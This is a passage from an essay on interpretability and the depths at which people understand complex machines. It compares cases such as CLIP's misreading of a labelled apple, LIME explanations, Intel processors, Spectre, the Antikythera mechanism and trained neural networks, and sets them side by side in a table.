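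Kästner and Crook give an example in which only knowing the mechanism was enough to explain a model's mistake. CLIP, an image model, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the important parts of a picture would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and allowed them to predict similar ones, though it didn't come close to explaining the whole model.

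Some people need only an explanation of a decision. Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains another system's diagnosis with a short list of reasons, such as sneezing, a headache and no fatigue for "flu". LIME produces the list by fitting a simple model to the system's answers for similar patients. The original system never uses such a list, so an engineer could learn little from it about repairing the system. But a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis makes sense for this patient would get nothing useful from thousands of neuron values.

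### The cases side by side

| Case | Who understands it | To what depth | For what purpose | How they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Core i7 | Hundreds of engineers, each responsible for some of it | From instructions to transistors, with software handling most of the gates | To sell a processor that works | Simulation, proof and tests of the first chips |
| The Spectre leak | Outside researchers, then chip makers | The parts that guess, store and restore data | To keep secrets safe | Attacks on real processors |
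| A defective data-centre chip | The owner's engineers | Often the faulty core, sometimes the instruction | To protect customers' data | Repeated tests on the same chip |
| The PW4098 engine | 60 design teams | Every component, but not every dependence between them | To build a durable engine | Engine tests and years of service |
| A laptop in 1880 | Imagined scientists | Programs and many instructions | To find out how it works | Writing programs and timing them |
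| The Antikythera mechanism | Several research groups | Most of the surviving gears | To learn what the Greeks built | Tooth counts, inscriptions and astronomy |
| The 6502 | Its designers, and later a few enthusiasts | Every transistor, though the netlist doesn't show what each is for | To preserve the chip's design | Running Atari games on the copy |
| Project Oberon | One patient reader | From applications to the processor's logic | To teach and to have a system one can fully understand | Reading the code and running it |
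| A trained network | Its developers and other researchers | All the arithmetic, but few of the mechanisms | To predict and control what it does | Changing the network and testing predictions |

In every row, people stop at some depth and rely on something they haven't explained. Wirth stopped at the FPGA, and Intel's circuit designers rely on the factory's transistor models. The depth they need depends on their purpose. For example, the owner of a bad chip can stop once they have found the faulty core, while its maker has to look further.

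In all these checks, people compare their explanation with something outside it, which can be the machine itself, a second description or, for the Antikythera mechanism, the movements of the Moon. The comparison is weaker when the two share a source, as with the Pentium's checksum.

The cases differ most in how much a successful check covers. Atari games test the 6502 only on the instructions they use, and engine tests cover only the conditions that engineers create. Intel's proofs cover every input that meets their stated conditions, whether or not anyone tests it. Experiments on neural networks usually support an explanation only for inputs like the ones researchers tested, which may be enough to correct a known fault but not to rule out others.

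They also differ in whether anyone is trying to make the machine fail. Nobody is trying to exploit an archaeologist's miscount of a gear's teeth, and most of the Pentium's users never ran a calculation that used its bad table cells. An attacker looks for the facts that designers left out, so a gap that would be harmless in an ordinary calculation can become the most important thing to know about the machine.
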